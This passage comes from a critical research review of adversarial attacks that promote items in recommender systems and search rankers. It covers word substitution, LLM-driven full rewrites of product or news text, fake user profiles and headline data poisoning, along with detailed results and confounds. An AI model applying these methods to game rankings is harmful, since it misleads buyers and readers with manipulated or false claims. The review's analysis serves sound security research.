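This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either. TextRec-Attack can add and delete words as well as replace them, and the table doesn't include the hit ratios of unedited items. Wang and colleagues also put the edited text into the training data, whereas Zhang and colleagues edit titles after training. Wang and colleagues' items have descriptions as well as titles, so changing a few words may alter a smaller part of the text. But these last two differences apply to both TextRec-Attack and TextFooler, so they can't explain why TextRec-Attack did so much better. The results suggest that small edits can do harm, but that they are usually ineffective without good feedback.

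Yang and colleagues later reran all four of Zhang and colleagues' attacks on musical instruments from Amazon and businesses from Yelp. They found successful examples of each attack, so the attacks can work outside the original three categories. But they kept only the successful attacks, which they used to train and test a detector, so we can't tell from their data how often the attacks succeed or how large the average gain is.

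### Word substitution in search engines

Search engines face a similar problem, since a website's owner can reword a page to make it rank higher for a particular query. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attacks BERT-based search rankers using only the positions of documents in the results. The attack trains a surrogate model on the ranker's results and uses the surrogate's gradients to find the important words in a document. It also uses the gradients to estimate how each word's vector should change, and picks a synonym whose vector is close to the desired one. It then tests the edited document on the real ranker and keeps the synonym only if the document has moved up.

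They tested it on 200 queries, with nine documents per query from positions 11 to 100. It moved 96.7 per cent of the documents up while changing 4.0 per cent of their words. For short passages, it moved 91.4 per cent up while changing 7.8 per cent of the words. These success rates count any rise, even by one place, which is a lenient standard. Replacing the first 50 words of each document with random words moved 65.9 per cent of the documents up, but this rarely worked on passages.

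Wu and colleagues tested versions of their attack with parts removed or randomised, and the results support the importance of feedback. Replacing the gradient-based changes to the word vectors with random ones reduced the success rate on documents only from 96.7 to 94.7 per cent. Choosing which words to attack at random reduced it to 86.1 per cent. Removing the final step reduced it to 39.6 per cent. That step both restricts the substitutes to synonyms and checks each one against the victim's ranking, so the fall can't be attributed to the check alone. But restricting substitutes to synonyms would normally make an attack harder, so losing the check is the more likely reason.

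Three human judges also rated how well the edited documents preserved the original meaning, using 0 (unrelated), 1 (partly consistent) or 2 (completely consistent). PRADA averaged 1.37, so even an attack limited to synonyms often changed the meaning to some extent. A cruder method that replaced part of the document with words from the query averaged 0.43.

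## Attacks that rewrite the whole item text

Most attacks on text classifiers keep their edits small so that a human reader won't notice them. Sellers have less reason to do this because, as Wang and colleagues point out, merchants often control the text of their own listings. A seller can replace a whole description and still have an ordinary-looking listing. If the product is new, the platform has no earlier version to compare it with.

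A full rewrite can move an item's vector much further than changing a few words, because it can replace every word vector in the average. It also makes the cause of any gain in score harder to find, because the new text may differ from the old in tone, length, topic and factual claims at once.

### Training a language model to write for the ranking

Oh and colleagues call their attack ATR, for adversarial text rewriting. The main version, ATR-2FT, trains a small language model in two phases. In the first, the model makes 10 passes through all the product descriptions in the dataset and learns how sellers describe books or electronics. The second phase takes two more passes and adds a term for promotion to the usual loss for predicting text:

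$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{promotion}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{promotion}} = \sum_{u} \sum_{i} \max\left(R_u - \Theta(u, i) + \lambda_1,\; 0\right)$$

The sums run over random samples of users and target items. $\Theta(u, i)$ is the recommender's score for item $i$, $R_u$ is the highest score that any item gets for user $u$, and $\lambda_1$ is a small margin, set to 0.01. If a reader's top book scores 4.60 and the target book scores 4.20, the pair adds 0.41 to the loss. If the target's score rises to 4.61, the pair adds nothing until the next update of $R_u$, and training can concentrate on readers for whom the target still trails. Oh and colleagues chose this form because maximising the score directly would keep raising the scores of items that are already at the top.

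During training, the language model also serves as the recommender's text encoder. It turns a description into a vector, the frozen recommender scores that vector, and the gradient adjusts the language model. The promotion term therefore never scores text that the model has written. The attack relies on the adjusted model also writing text that scores well in the final test, which uses a different encoder, SBERT. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so the evidence has to come from the results. Neither term in the formula compares the new description with the old one.

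Calculating the gradient requires white-box access. In the black-box version, the attacker trains a surrogate model on observations collected with fake user profiles. Oh and colleagues give the example of 5,000 profiles with up to 50 interactions or queries each, for a maximum of 250,000 observations. If the victim is a sequential recommender, which predicts the next item from the order of earlier ones, each fake user starts with a random item and repeatedly picks something from the recommended list. For other recommenders, the fake users interact with random items, and the attacker records the scores that the victim predicts for further items. The attacker then trains the surrogate to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the victim's.

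This goes beyond the threat model, in which the seller cannot create users and sees only ranks or ranked lists. She also has to know which type of recommender she is attacking. Oh and colleagues used a recommender called UniSRec as the surrogate for sequential victims, and one of the two victims was UniSRec itself, which probably made that victim easier to imitate.

A second version, ATR-ICL, requires no further training. The attacker shows a larger language model, Llama-2 7B, a few descriptions that ATR-2FT has rewritten and asks it to rewrite the target item's description in the same style. Oh and colleagues class this as a black-box attack, but someone must first run ATR-2FT to produce the examples.

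### Results on books, electronics and films

The table gives results for Amazon books on two of the four victim models. The share of top-20 places is the proportion of places in users' top-20 lists that go to the target books. The ATR-2FT rows use OPT, a small language model that generates text from left to right.

| Description | HybridMF, average rank | HybridMF, share of top-20 places | UniSRec, average rank | UniSRec, share of top-20 places |
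|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 542.5 | 10.9% | 552.1 | 8.8% |
| GPT-4 rewrite | 579.4 | 12.3% | 522.8 | 9.0% |
| Llama-2 rewrite | 635.3 | 7.1% | 546.2 | 9.3% |
| ATR-ICL (Llama-2 with examples) | 536.1 | 35.7% | 433.0 | 16.2% |
| ATR-2FT, black-box | 385.0 | 55.2% | 456.5 | 14.7% |
| ATR-2FT, white-box | 366.0 | 55.9% | 394.8 | 18.0% |

These ranks fit lists of about 1,100 books that include all 100 targets, and they can't refer to the whole catalogue. Oh and colleagues chose about 100 targets at random from roughly 10,000 books, so the unedited targets should average about position 5,000 in a full ranking. In a list of 1,100, a random book would average position 550.5 and the targets would fill 9.1 per cent of the places, close to the values for the original descriptions. In a ranking of the full catalogue, the targets would compete with about ten times as many other books and would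 probably take far fewer of the top 20 places after the attack.

Even so, the white-box attack on HybridMF raises the number of target books in the average reader's top 20 from two to about 11, and the black-box attack is almost as effective. The other two victim models, FDSA and AMR, are less affected, in AMR's case apparently because of how it was trained. On AMR, the white-box attack improves the targets' average rank from 549.0 to 497.1 but barely changes their share of the top 20, so the gains are further down the list.

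White-box access didn't always help. With POINTER, a model that builds a new text around keywords from the original, the black-box attack on HybridMF reached a better average rank (380.7) than the white-box attack (464.7). Oh and colleagues suggest that the black-box attacks work well because their surrogate model gives text a high weight. This result is a reason for caution about small differences between versions of ATR.

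The GPT-4 rewrites show that polished prose doesn't consistently improve an item's rank. They worsened the average rank of books on HybridMF from 542.5 to 579.4, but improved it on UniSRec. On HybridMF, they improved the average rank of electronics from 871.6 to 760.8 and of films from 118.4 to 107.3. The white-box attack improved these two ranks much more, to 539.9 and 73.9.

An ablation, in which the researchers remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, tests the two phases on HybridMF.

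| Training of the language model | Average rank | Predicted rating (out of 5) | Share of top-20 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 542.5 | 4.264 | 10.9% |
| First phase only | 550.5 | 4.248 | 23.1% |
| Second phase only | 398.0 | 4.334 | 46.6% |
| Both phases | 366.0 | 4.403 | 55.9% |

The second phase accounts for most of the improvement, so training against the recommender's scores produces text that ranks higher. The whole gain in rank comes from a rise of only 0.14 in the predicted rating, so the books' scores are tightly packed. But the ablation covers only one victim recommender, one dataset and one language model. It also varies how the language model was trained, not what the text contains, so it can't be used to determine whether the new descriptions ranked higher because of their claims, their topics or their tone.

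The experiments also leave out the items that depend most on their text, because Oh and colleagues removed products with fewer than 10 interactions and those with short descriptions. Rewriting the text of a brand-new listing might have a stronger effect.

### Imitating popular products

TextSimu, an attack by Wang and colleagues, rewrites an unpopular product's text to resemble the texts of popular products, on the theory that these contain what most users like and what the recommender favours. The attack needs neither gradients nor a surrogate model.

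The attack first finds the popular product whose text is most similar to the target's and uses it as a reference. It then takes the 50 most similar popular products and links words that appear next to each other in their texts. The TextRank algorithm gives high scores to words with many links to other high-scoring words. A language model then removes the generic words, leaving 20 keywords.

Five copies of a language model, each with its own sales persona, rewrite the target's text to follow the reference and include the keywords. A further step merges the drafts. The attacker submits the result and uses a limited number of queries to check whether the recommender now suggests the product more often. In later rounds, a randomly chosen copy receives the earlier drafts and the feedback, and either proposes a new version or passes. The process stops when the feedback is good enough or the rounds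 run out.

The next table gives the hit ratio at 50 for beauty products, where the average product scores about 0.0054. "Another product's text" means replacing a product's whole text with that of a randomly chosen product.

| Victim | Another product's text | ATR-2FT | TextSimu |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoRec | 0.0022 | 0.0087 | 0.0281 |
| ZESRec | 0.0034 | 0.0097 | 0.0315 |
| UniSRec | 0.0046 | 0.0314 | 0.0511 |
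| RecFormer | 0.0064 | 0.0588 | 0.0742 |

TextSimu raised unpopular products to 5 to 14 times the average hit ratio. Its hit ratios on office products were lower (0.0088 to 0.0125), but that catalogue has more than 200,000 items, so they were still 36 to 51 times the average. TextSimu beat ATR-2FT on every victim in all three categories. Wang and colleagues don't say how much access they gave ATR-2FT to the victims, so TextSimu's advantage may partly reflect differences in feedback.

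The attack works without a powerful language model. The main results use GPT-4o mini, but with Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, the hit ratio was still 0.0181 on MoRec and 0.0643 on RecFormer. Adding the simplest kind of fake users raised the hit ratio on RecFormer from 0.0742 to 0.0989. Wang and colleagues also propose RewriteDetection, a detector for these texts.

*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PUDA, an attack that combines imitation with fake users from the start. It targets recommenders that give a language model a written instruction and a user's history and ask it for the next item. Outsiders can't see the instruction, so PUDA has to guess it. A language model proposes instructions that could explain a sample of users' histories and next purchases. PUDA scores each instruction by how well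 a surrogate language model predicts those purchases with it, then combines and alters the best ones until the score stops improving. The surrogate has 1 billion parameters, and the victim has 3 billion.

PUDA then looks for titles to imitate among popular items and among items that the surrogate recommends often although few people have bought them. Popularity can't easily explain why the surrogate recommends the second group, so something in their titles may be responsible. A language model summarises the titles' typical genre words, structure and tone, then rewrites the target's title to match while keeping the product's core name. Finally, the attacker adds fake users, equal in number to 2 per cent of the real users, and gives them histories that place the target alongside popular items. The victim model trains on these histories.

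### Added claims and borrowed phrasing

In Wang and colleagues' worked example, TextSimu changes both claims and style. The product is a three-pack of lavender soap, and the reference is a French soap that its maker describes as artisanal and quad-milled. The final text keeps the brand, scent, weight and ingredients listed in the original, but it also states that the soap is handcrafted and quad-milled, which the original doesn't support. Other additions, such as a promise that the scent turns a daily routine into an escape, mainly change the tone. The final text does retain the original's core information, as Wang and colleagues say, but a buyer who trusts it would also believe new things about how the soap is made, so the edit is semantic.

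They report no version of the attack without the keywords or without the reference text, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from claims and how much from phrasing. The keywords themselves include both factual claims, such as "milled", and words that are little more than praise, such as "elegant". The feedback is a further confound because it can steer the rewriting towards whatever works on this recommender, whether or not popular products have it.

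Text taken from another product achieved only about a tenth of TextSimu's hit ratio on beauty products, even though it had a real seller's phrasing and a full set of product attributes. Sounding like an ordinary listing is therefore not enough to explain TextSimu's higher hit ratio.

The best evidence for an effect of phrasing comes from ATR-ICL. Llama-2 wrote both the plain rewrites and the ATR-ICL rewrites, and the main difference is that ATR-ICL also gave it examples. The examples improved the average rank of books on all four victims, most clearly on UniSRec (from 546.2 to 433.0), and the rank of electronics and films on HybridMF. They describe other products, so they contain no facts about the target, and Llama-2 was instructed to follow their style. However, Oh and colleagues report that ATR-ICL often produced descriptions unrelated to the product, so Llama-2 may have picked up topics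 and claims from the examples as well as phrasing. The results are therefore not strong evidence that style alone can promote an item.

Zhao and colleagues argue from PUDA's results that small edits aren't enough to influence these recommenders and that titles rich in product attributes work better. The next table shows the hit ratio at 50, as a percentage, for five of the least popular items in each catalogue. GoodReads contains books and Steam contains computer games.

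| Attack | Beauty | GoodReads | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0317 | 0 | 0.0843 |
| Typos (DeepWordBug) | 0.0318 | 0.0187 | 0.1266 |
| Typos and random fake users | 0.0450 | 0.0375 | 0.1300 |
| Punctuation (PuncAttack) | 0.0238 | 0.0657 | 0.1265 |
| Punctuation and random fake users | 0.0318 | 0.0552 | 0.1470 |
| PUDA | 0.0927 | 0.0657 | 0.1635 |

The results on beauty products support their argument, but the results on books don't. On GoodReads, punctuation marks alone achieved the same hit ratio as PUDA without any fake users. On Steam, they achieved about half of PUDA's gain. The recommenders therefore responded to a purely stylistic edit on both datasets.

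The hit ratios are also very small. If the hit ratio is the share of users who see a target item, PUDA raised the number of these users on beauty products from about 13 to 37 out of 40,226, using about 800 fake accounts. On GoodReads, a hit ratio of 0.0657 per cent is four users. A difference of a few users could change the ranking of the attacks.

PUDA's row doesn't isolate the effect of the title, because it includes fake users whose histories were built using the surrogate. In a separate comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that fake users with such histories strengthened typo and synonym attacks more than random fake users did. Some of PUDA's advantage over the other attacks may therefore come from its fake users.

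The example given for the value of attributes is an eyebrow pencil whose new title adds "long-wearing" and a weight of 0.04 oz. The ranking scores beside the different versions of this title match the averages for all the beauty targets, which include the effect of the fake users, so they don't show how much these two attributes helped this pencil.

### Editing articles that readers have already clicked

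*Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on News Recommendation System by Content Perturbation* describes TDP-CP, an attack that promotes a target article by changing the headlines of older articles that people have already clicked. It replaces single words in those headlines with words from the target's headline and leaves the target's own text unchanged. When the recommender is next trained, it learns from records in which people seem to have clicked on headlines containing the target's words.

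Each replacement has a risk score, which is the sum of how often users clicked the edited article and the distance between the vectors of the old and new words, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In the main experiments, the attacker can make up to 30 replacements for each target, with a total risk score of at most 40. A reinforcement learning system, which improves by trial and error, chooses the articles and words. Retraining a recommender after each trial would take almost a minute each time, so the attack instead estimates the effect from gradients in about 1.4 seconds. These estimates were 98.7 per cent accurate on average. The attacker practises on two substitute recommenders because she can't inspect the real one.

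The results use the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the target's position, so higher is better.

| Replacements | DeepFM | NAML | NRMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.152 | 0.163 |
| Chosen at random | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.176 |
| Chosen by a simple rule | 0.253 | 0.240 | 0.252 |
| Chosen by TDP-CP | 0.291 | 0.290 | 0.328 |

For NRMS, the improvement equals a move from about sixth place to third. The lists must be short, since an article placed at random in a list of 23 would score about 0.16. The random replacements also put the target's words into old headlines but had little effect, so the choice of article and word matters a lot. The attack affected NRMS more than NAML. This would be expected if NAML's other inputs dilute the effect of a headline edit, but the two recommenders also differ in other ways.

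TDP-CP requires unusual access. The attacker needs every user's click history and the ability to edit old articles, which may belong to many different publishers.

The target article's claims don't change, but the edited headlines may become false. The only check on their meaning is the distance between word vectors, and words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts. Changing "Win" to "Loss" in a basketball headline could therefore count as a low-risk edit. The study didn't have people judge whether the edited headlines still described their articles correctly.

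### Checks on the truth of rewritten text

Oh and colleagues asked people to judge how realistic ATR's texts were, but not whether they were true. Five raters each saw 20 sets of three descriptions: the original, a version by ATR-2FT and one by GPT-2, an older language model. They chose the most realistic description in each set without knowing which was which. They chose ATR's version 32 times and GPT-2's 9 times. If they chose exactly one description per set, they chose the original the other 59 times.

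Raters found ATR's descriptions more convincing than GPT-2's, but GPT-2 is a weak baseline because it continued the original text instead of rewriting it. Raters preferred the original almost twice as often as ATR's version, which shows that they often noticed something wrong with ATR's text. Each rater saw different sets, so agreement between raters cannot be measured. An invented claim can also make a description seem more realistic, especially to someone who has never seen the product.

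ATR's high BERTScore is also weak evidence, because one false detail in a 100-word description barely changes the score. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rewritten descriptions contain invented content. For example, one ATR-ICL rewrite presents a book's author as its main character. They argue that such errors matter less in an attack, since the attacker mainly wants a higher rank. That may be right for the attacker, but because of these errors, ATR's results can't show how far a truthful rewrite would move a product in the ranking.

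They suggest that POINTER could reduce the problem because it has to keep keywords from the original. POINTER was much less effective than OPT in the white-box attack on HybridMF (464.7 against 366.0), possibly because it has to stay close to the original. But the two did about equally well in the black-box attack, and POINTER is also a smaller model, so it is unclear how much staying close to the original weakens the attack, if at all.

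Wang and colleagues describe no check that TextSimu's rewrites are true. They define the attacker as someone who writes untrue text to increase sales, so the soap's new manufacturing process fits that definition. In the later study, Zhao and colleagues, who include Wang and two of his co-authors, criticise such rewrites as misleading and easy to detect. PUDA accepts a new title only if it is similar enough to the old one. For beauty products, the cosine similarity of the two titles' vectors must be at least 0.9, and the words the titles share must make up at least 70 per cent of the different words in the two combined.

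The eyebrow pencil's new title doesn't appear to meet the second condition. Even if "Water Proof" and "Waterproof" count as the same word, the old and new titles share only about two-thirds of their words. The procedure allows this because it uses the best title found so far if it runs out of attempts. More importantly, a similarity score doesn't measure whether the pencil lasts a long time or weighs 0.04 oz. Both details may be true and may appear elsewhere in the listing, but they aren't in the original title, and the attack has no step that looks them up.

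*C3H* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) attacks recommenders that use both text and images. Its text edits only delete and reorder words, which avoids inventing claims about the product. The attack uses public models to find phrases that match the product's image, moves these to the front, and removes filler words and words with negative sentiment. It also crops or brightens the image, and it does not query the victim recommender.

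On a collection of short videos, the full attack raised the share of users who saw a target in their top 20 from 0 to 27.3 per cent. The text edits alone raised it to 18.2 per cent, but fifteen other attacks, including some that changed only the image, achieved between 15.8 and 19.7 per cent in the same test. Guan and colleagues had selected nine targets that the unattacked recommender didn't place prominently, so almost any disturbance may have been enough to lift them. On beauty products, the text edits alone also did no better than the other attacks. These results therefore provide little evidence that rearranging a seller's existing words is an especially good way to promote an item.

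Deleting words can also make a text misleading. Removing the negative words from a warning that a cream may irritate sensitive skin could leave a description that mentions sensitive skin but not the irritation. Every remaining word would come from the original, so the text would still score high on an automatic measure of overlap.

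## A news experiment on style, sentiment and persona

LANCE, the attack that Zhao and colleagues designed for news recommenders, also rewrites whole texts, but it learns from failed rewrites as well as successful ones. It varies the style, sentiment and author persona of thousands of articles, but the experiment doesn't directly test the conjecture that self-attention makes a recommender more sensitive to meaning than to style. Zhao and colleagues proposed that conjecture afterwards to explain one unexpected result.

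### How LANCE learns to rewrite

LANCE uses two language models. The first, GPT-4o, is called the explorer. It rewrites the titles and abstracts of 3,000 articles from the MIND training data, once for each of five writing styles (narrative, persuasive, journalistic, humorous and conversational), three sentiments (positive, negative and neutral) and six personas, which range from objective to opinionated. That gives 14 versions of each article, or about 42,000 in total.

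The recommender under attack then ranks these versions. A version is a success if it moves its article from outside the top $K$ places to inside them, for a chosen $K$ such as 50, and a failure if it doesn't improve the article's position. (The printed formula for failures has its inequality reversed, but the description in words is clear.) A version that lifts an article from position 400 to 200 is neither, so the attack doesn't learn from it.

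The second model, the reflector, is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It learns from sets of three texts: an original article $t$, a successful version $s^+$ and a failed version $s^-$. The training method, direct preference optimisation, reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{p(s^+ \mid t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(s^+ \mid t)} - \log \frac{p(s^- \mid t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(s^- \mid t)} \right] \right)$$

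Here $p$ is the probability that the reflector would write a given version, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the successful version about 150 times as likely and the failed one about 1/150 as likely, the loss falls to 0.31.

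This formula depends only on which version did better in the ranking. If successful versions tend to exaggerate a claim and failed ones don't, the reflector can learn to exaggerate. Both models are instructed to keep the original's core information, but the training doesn't penalise them for changing it.

After training, the reflector rewrites 300 articles from the test period, 100 from each of three popularity bands, without any feedback on them. Training still requires a lot of feedback, because the attacker must learn how the recommender ranks every trial version. A real publisher might have to publish thousands of variants of old stories to get these rankings.

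### Results on three recommenders

Zhao and colleagues tested LANCE on the recommenders NAML, NRMS and LSTUR. NRMS reads only titles, LSTUR reads titles and topic categories, and NAML also reads abstracts. LSTUR uses a recurrent network to summarise each reader's history.

Their main measure is boost success, the share of cases in which the rewrite improves an article's position. The next table gives boost success and exposure. ATR-2FT is the two-phase attack by Oh and colleagues, adapted to news.

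| Text | NAML, success | NAML, exposure | NRMS, success | NRMS, exposure | LSTUR, success | LSTUR, exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.29 | – | 0.11 | – | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ATR-2FT | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| LANCE with Llama as explorer | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| LANCE | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.08 |

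A rewrite that moved articles up and down at random would have a boost success of about 0.5. LANCE does clearly better than this on NAML but only modestly better on the other two. Plain rewrites by three language models scored between 0.41 and 0.45, so they moved articles down more often than up. Showing the language models popular articles from the same category raised these scores by at most 0.04. Zhao and colleagues suggest that popular news topics change too quickly for imitation to work.

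They also say that plain rewrites improved exposure, but exposure rose only with NAML. It fell slightly with NRMS, from 0.11 to 0.09 or 0.10, and hardly changed with LSTUR.

LANCE improved the average rank by 2,876 places on NAML, 2,293 on NRMS and 1,436 on LSTUR. The average ranks suggest a catalogue of about 42,000 articles, so a recommender that filled its top-50 lists at random would include about 0.35 of the 300 targets in each list. LANCE raised exposure on NAML to more than twice this baseline. On NRMS, where the recommender had ranked the targets poorly, exposure rose to slightly above the baseline, and on LSTUR it stayed far below.

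Part of the difference between the victim models may come from their accuracy before the attack, when LSTUR had an AUC of only 0.604, compared with 0.664 for NRMS and 0.685 for NAML. The attack barely affected accuracy, lowering AUC by at most 0.12 per cent in relative terms, so a platform that monitors only overall accuracy would probably miss it.

### Why negative rewrites did better

To compare kinds of rewriting, Zhao and colleagues also had the explorer rewrite the target articles and asked GPT-4o to label each version as positive, negative or neutral. Negative and neutral versions produced more successes than positive ones. The researchers explain that negative news makes readers curious, which leads to more clicks and higher rankings, while positive news lacks urgency.

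This can't have happened in the experiment, because the recommenders' parameters stayed fixed, no reader saw the rewritten articles, and no new clicks reached the system. Any advantage for negative versions must come from associations the recommenders had already learned from clicks in November 2019. For example, if many readers had clicked on stories about crimes and accidents, words from those headlines could have high word scores for much of the audience. A gloomier rewrite that used such words would then score higher. Curiosity may have caused some of the original clicks, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

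The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because the comparison counts successes without dividing by the number of versions in each group. GPT-4o labelled the style and persona versions too, and if it called most of them neutral, neutral rewriting had more chances to succeed. A negative version can also change both the claim and the mood, so even if the advantage is real, we can't tell which change caused it.

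Zhao and colleagues present the result as specific to news because they read earlier work by Zhang and colleagues as showing that positive descriptions help in shopping. But when Zhang and colleagues tested RecFormer, adding praise to product titles didn't raise exposure.

### The result behind the conjecture

The conjecture comes from a test of whether an attack trained on one recommender works on another. Zhao and colleagues trained three reflectors, each on one recommender's rankings, and a fourth on the rankings from all three. The next table shows how well these reflectors worked against NAML.

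| Rankings used for training | Boost success | Average rank | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAML | 0.69 | 18,125 | 0.79 |
| LSTUR | 0.58 | 20,018 | 0.74 |
| NRMS | 0.53 | 20,518 | 0.44 |
| All three | 0.56 | 19,941 | 0.94 |

They found that training on all three did worse than training on LSTUR alone. They suggest this may be because NRMS uses multi-head self-attention to identify key words, which makes it "more sensitive to semantic rather than stylistic rewrites". They think adding NRMS data confuses the reflector, which then does poorly on NAML.

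But training on all three did worse only in boost success, with 0.56 against 0.58. If boost success counts articles, that is a difference of six out of 300, and the paper reports no margin of error. The average rank was 77 places better with all three. This version also put the most articles in front of NAML's readers, with an exposure of 0.94 instead of 0.74, higher than even the version trained on NAML itself. That would be unlikely if training on all three had confused the reflector.

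The row for NRMS is better evidence for the conjecture. The reflector trained on NRMS alone had the worst results on NAML by every measure, which might happen if a different kind of rewrite works on NRMS. It also did worse on LSTUR than the reflector trained on NAML (0.55 against 0.58). However, NRMS is the only one of the three models that doesn't receive an article's topic category. A rewrite that makes a headline sound as if it belongs to another topic could therefore work well on NRMS but less well on NAML and LSTUR, which still receive the original category. The transfer results fit this explanation and the conjecture equally well.

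### Self-attention in all three victims

A more basic problem is that NAML and LSTUR also used self-attention to combine the words of a headline in this experiment, so it doesn't set NRMS apart. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt all three recommenders with the standard small version of BERT, which consists largely of self-attention layers, as the news encoder and trained it further on clicks.

It isn't clear how much of NRMS's own word-level attention remained. LANCE follows two earlier designs. *Revisiting Language Models in Neural News Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses first-token pooling and one further layer in the text encoder. Its NRMS-specific self-attention is in the user encoder, where it compares articles in a reader's history, not words in a headline. *Empowering News Recommendation with Pre-trained Language Models* keeps an additive attention layer on top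 of BERT.

The recommenders also read different amounts of text. NAML's input includes the abstract, so an attacker can change it much more. Zhao and colleagues use this difference to explain why ATR-2FT failed on NRMS and LSTUR. It could equally explain why LANCE worked best on NAML, whether the rewrites changed style or meaning.

### Whether the rewrites kept their meaning

None of the 14 versions changed only the style. A humorous or persuasive version may also drop a quantity or strengthen a claim, as the coffee headline did. GPT-4o could look up information online, so it may have added facts that weren't in the original article.

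LANCE's final rewrites had a BERTScore of 0.649 on both NAML and NRMS, almost the same as GPT-4o's plain rewrites (0.660 and 0.652). Zhao and colleagues consider these scores reasonable, but they give no score for two unrelated articles, so we can't tell how close in meaning a score of 0.65 is.

They also ran what they call a simulated user study, with GPT-4o in place of people. For each of 100 articles, GPT-4o was given LANCE's rewrite, ATR-2FT's rewrite and a random article from the same category, and chose the one that best preserved the original meaning. It voted five times per article, and LANCE won most often. This suggests LANCE stays closer to the original than ATR-2FT. But GPT-4o had to choose one of the three, so LANCE could win even when neither rewrite preserved the meaning. GPT-4o had also written the examples that LANCE learned from, and may have favoured text that resembled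 its own.

### Later runs of the attack

Two later studies reran LANCE, with different results. *From Enhancement to Exploitation* (Zhao, 2025), a doctoral thesis by LANCE's first author, repeats the conjecture unchanged but adds experiments on political news. It uses both the version of MIND from the original experiment and a larger one with 161,013 articles. Chen and colleagues reran the attack to test their defence, using a newer language model, Gemma 4, as the reflector. The table shows boost success on undefended recommenders.

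| Experiment | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all topics | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Zhao, politics, smaller dataset | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Zhao, politics, larger dataset | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Chen and colleagues, all topics | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

LANCE had little effect on the larger dataset. With NAML, the share of readers with at least one target article in their top 50 rose only from 6.9 to 7.4 per cent, compared with a rise from 44 to 89 per cent on the smaller dataset. A recommender trained on more clicks may have fewer quirks to exploit, but the thesis doesn't test this.

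As a rough check on meaning, Zhao also used a classifier to label each article as left, centre or right before and after rewriting. After LANCE's attack on NAML with the smaller dataset, 27 per cent of the articles kept their label. About 35 per cent would have matched if the new labels had been random but in the same proportions as the old ones. Plain GPT-4o rewrites kept the label 42 per cent of the time, so some of the changes probably come from rewriting in general or from errors by the classifier, which learned from whole articles.

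Rewrites trained to promote articles on NRMS changed the political slant of titles less often than those trained on the other recommenders. Titles kept their political-slant label in 54 per cent of cases on NRMS, 49 per cent on LSTUR and 44 per cent on NAML, and the order was the same on the larger dataset. If NRMS rewarded changes of meaning more than the other recommenders did, its rewrites might be expected to change the slant more often. The result is only weak evidence against that conjecture, because slant can depend on wording alone. The thesis gives the example of "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", which can refer to the same person.

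Changing the slant doesn't appear to be necessary for promotion. The thesis introduces a second attack, BALANCE, which trains the rewriting model to preserve slant as well as improve rank. On all three recommenders and both datasets, BALANCE's titles kept their slant more often than LANCE's and had higher boost success (0.86 against 0.67 on NAML with the smaller dataset). BALANCE also had more training data and an extra training stage, so these results don't show that preserving slant caused the higher boost success.

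The experiment by Chen and colleagues is a better comparison of encoders because all three recommenders read titles and categories and start from the same fixed BERT token vectors, with a trainable news encoder on top. LANCE improved the average rank by 2,275 places on NRMS, 1,444 on NAML and 959 on LSTUR. The instructions required each rewrite to preserve the original's meaning, including its quantities, attribution and certainty. If the rewrites did this, they mostly changed style, and NRMS was the most sensitive to those changes.

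That would contradict the conjecture, but Chen and colleagues didn't check the meaning of the rewrites used in this test. They also trained a separate reflector against each recommender, so NRMS may have been easier to learn to attack.

Their plain rewrites avoid the second problem because the language model received no feedback from any recommender. Boost success was nearly identical, at 0.503 on NAML, 0.511 on NRMS and 0.506 on LSTUR. This doesn't show that the encoders are equally sensitive, because boost success doesn't measure how far articles move. A recommender that moved half the articles up by 5,000 places and half down by 5,000 would have the same boost success as one that moved half up and half down by a single place.

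Training the reflector did not always make articles more visible either. On NRMS, exposure was 0.315 after LANCE and 0.395 after plain rewrites, and on LSTUR it was 0.150 and 0.202. Only on NAML was exposure slightly higher after LANCE (0.134 against 0.124). But in the original experiment, exposure on NRMS was more than four times as high after LANCE as after plain rewrites.

### A matched test

A direct test of the conjecture would compare two recommenders that differ only in how the news encoder combines words. One would use self-attention and the other a convolutional network like NAML's. Both would read titles only, start from the same fixed word vectors, learn from the same clicks, and use the same pooling and user encoder. Each would need several training runs, because results can vary with the random starting point.

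The edits would come in pairs, one stylistic and one semantic, that replace the same word. For example, "Heart Health" in the headline about coffee could become "Cardiac Health" (stylistic) or "Liver Health" (semantic). Because both edits replace the same single word, neither has an advantage from the size of the edit or the importance of the original word. The edits would be written without consulting the recommenders, since searching for effective edits would make the results depend on the quality of the search as well as the encoder's sensitivity.

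Human readers would then see each edited headline beside the original, without knowing which kind of edit was intended, and judge whether someone who trusted the new headline would believe something different. The researchers would keep only pairs of edits in which the readers agreed that one had changed the claim and the other hadn't.

For each kind of edit $k$, the average change in score is

$$D_k = \frac{1}{|U|\,|N|} \sum_{u \in U} \sum_{n \in N} \frac{\left| s(u, n_k) - s(u, n) \right|}{\tau}$$

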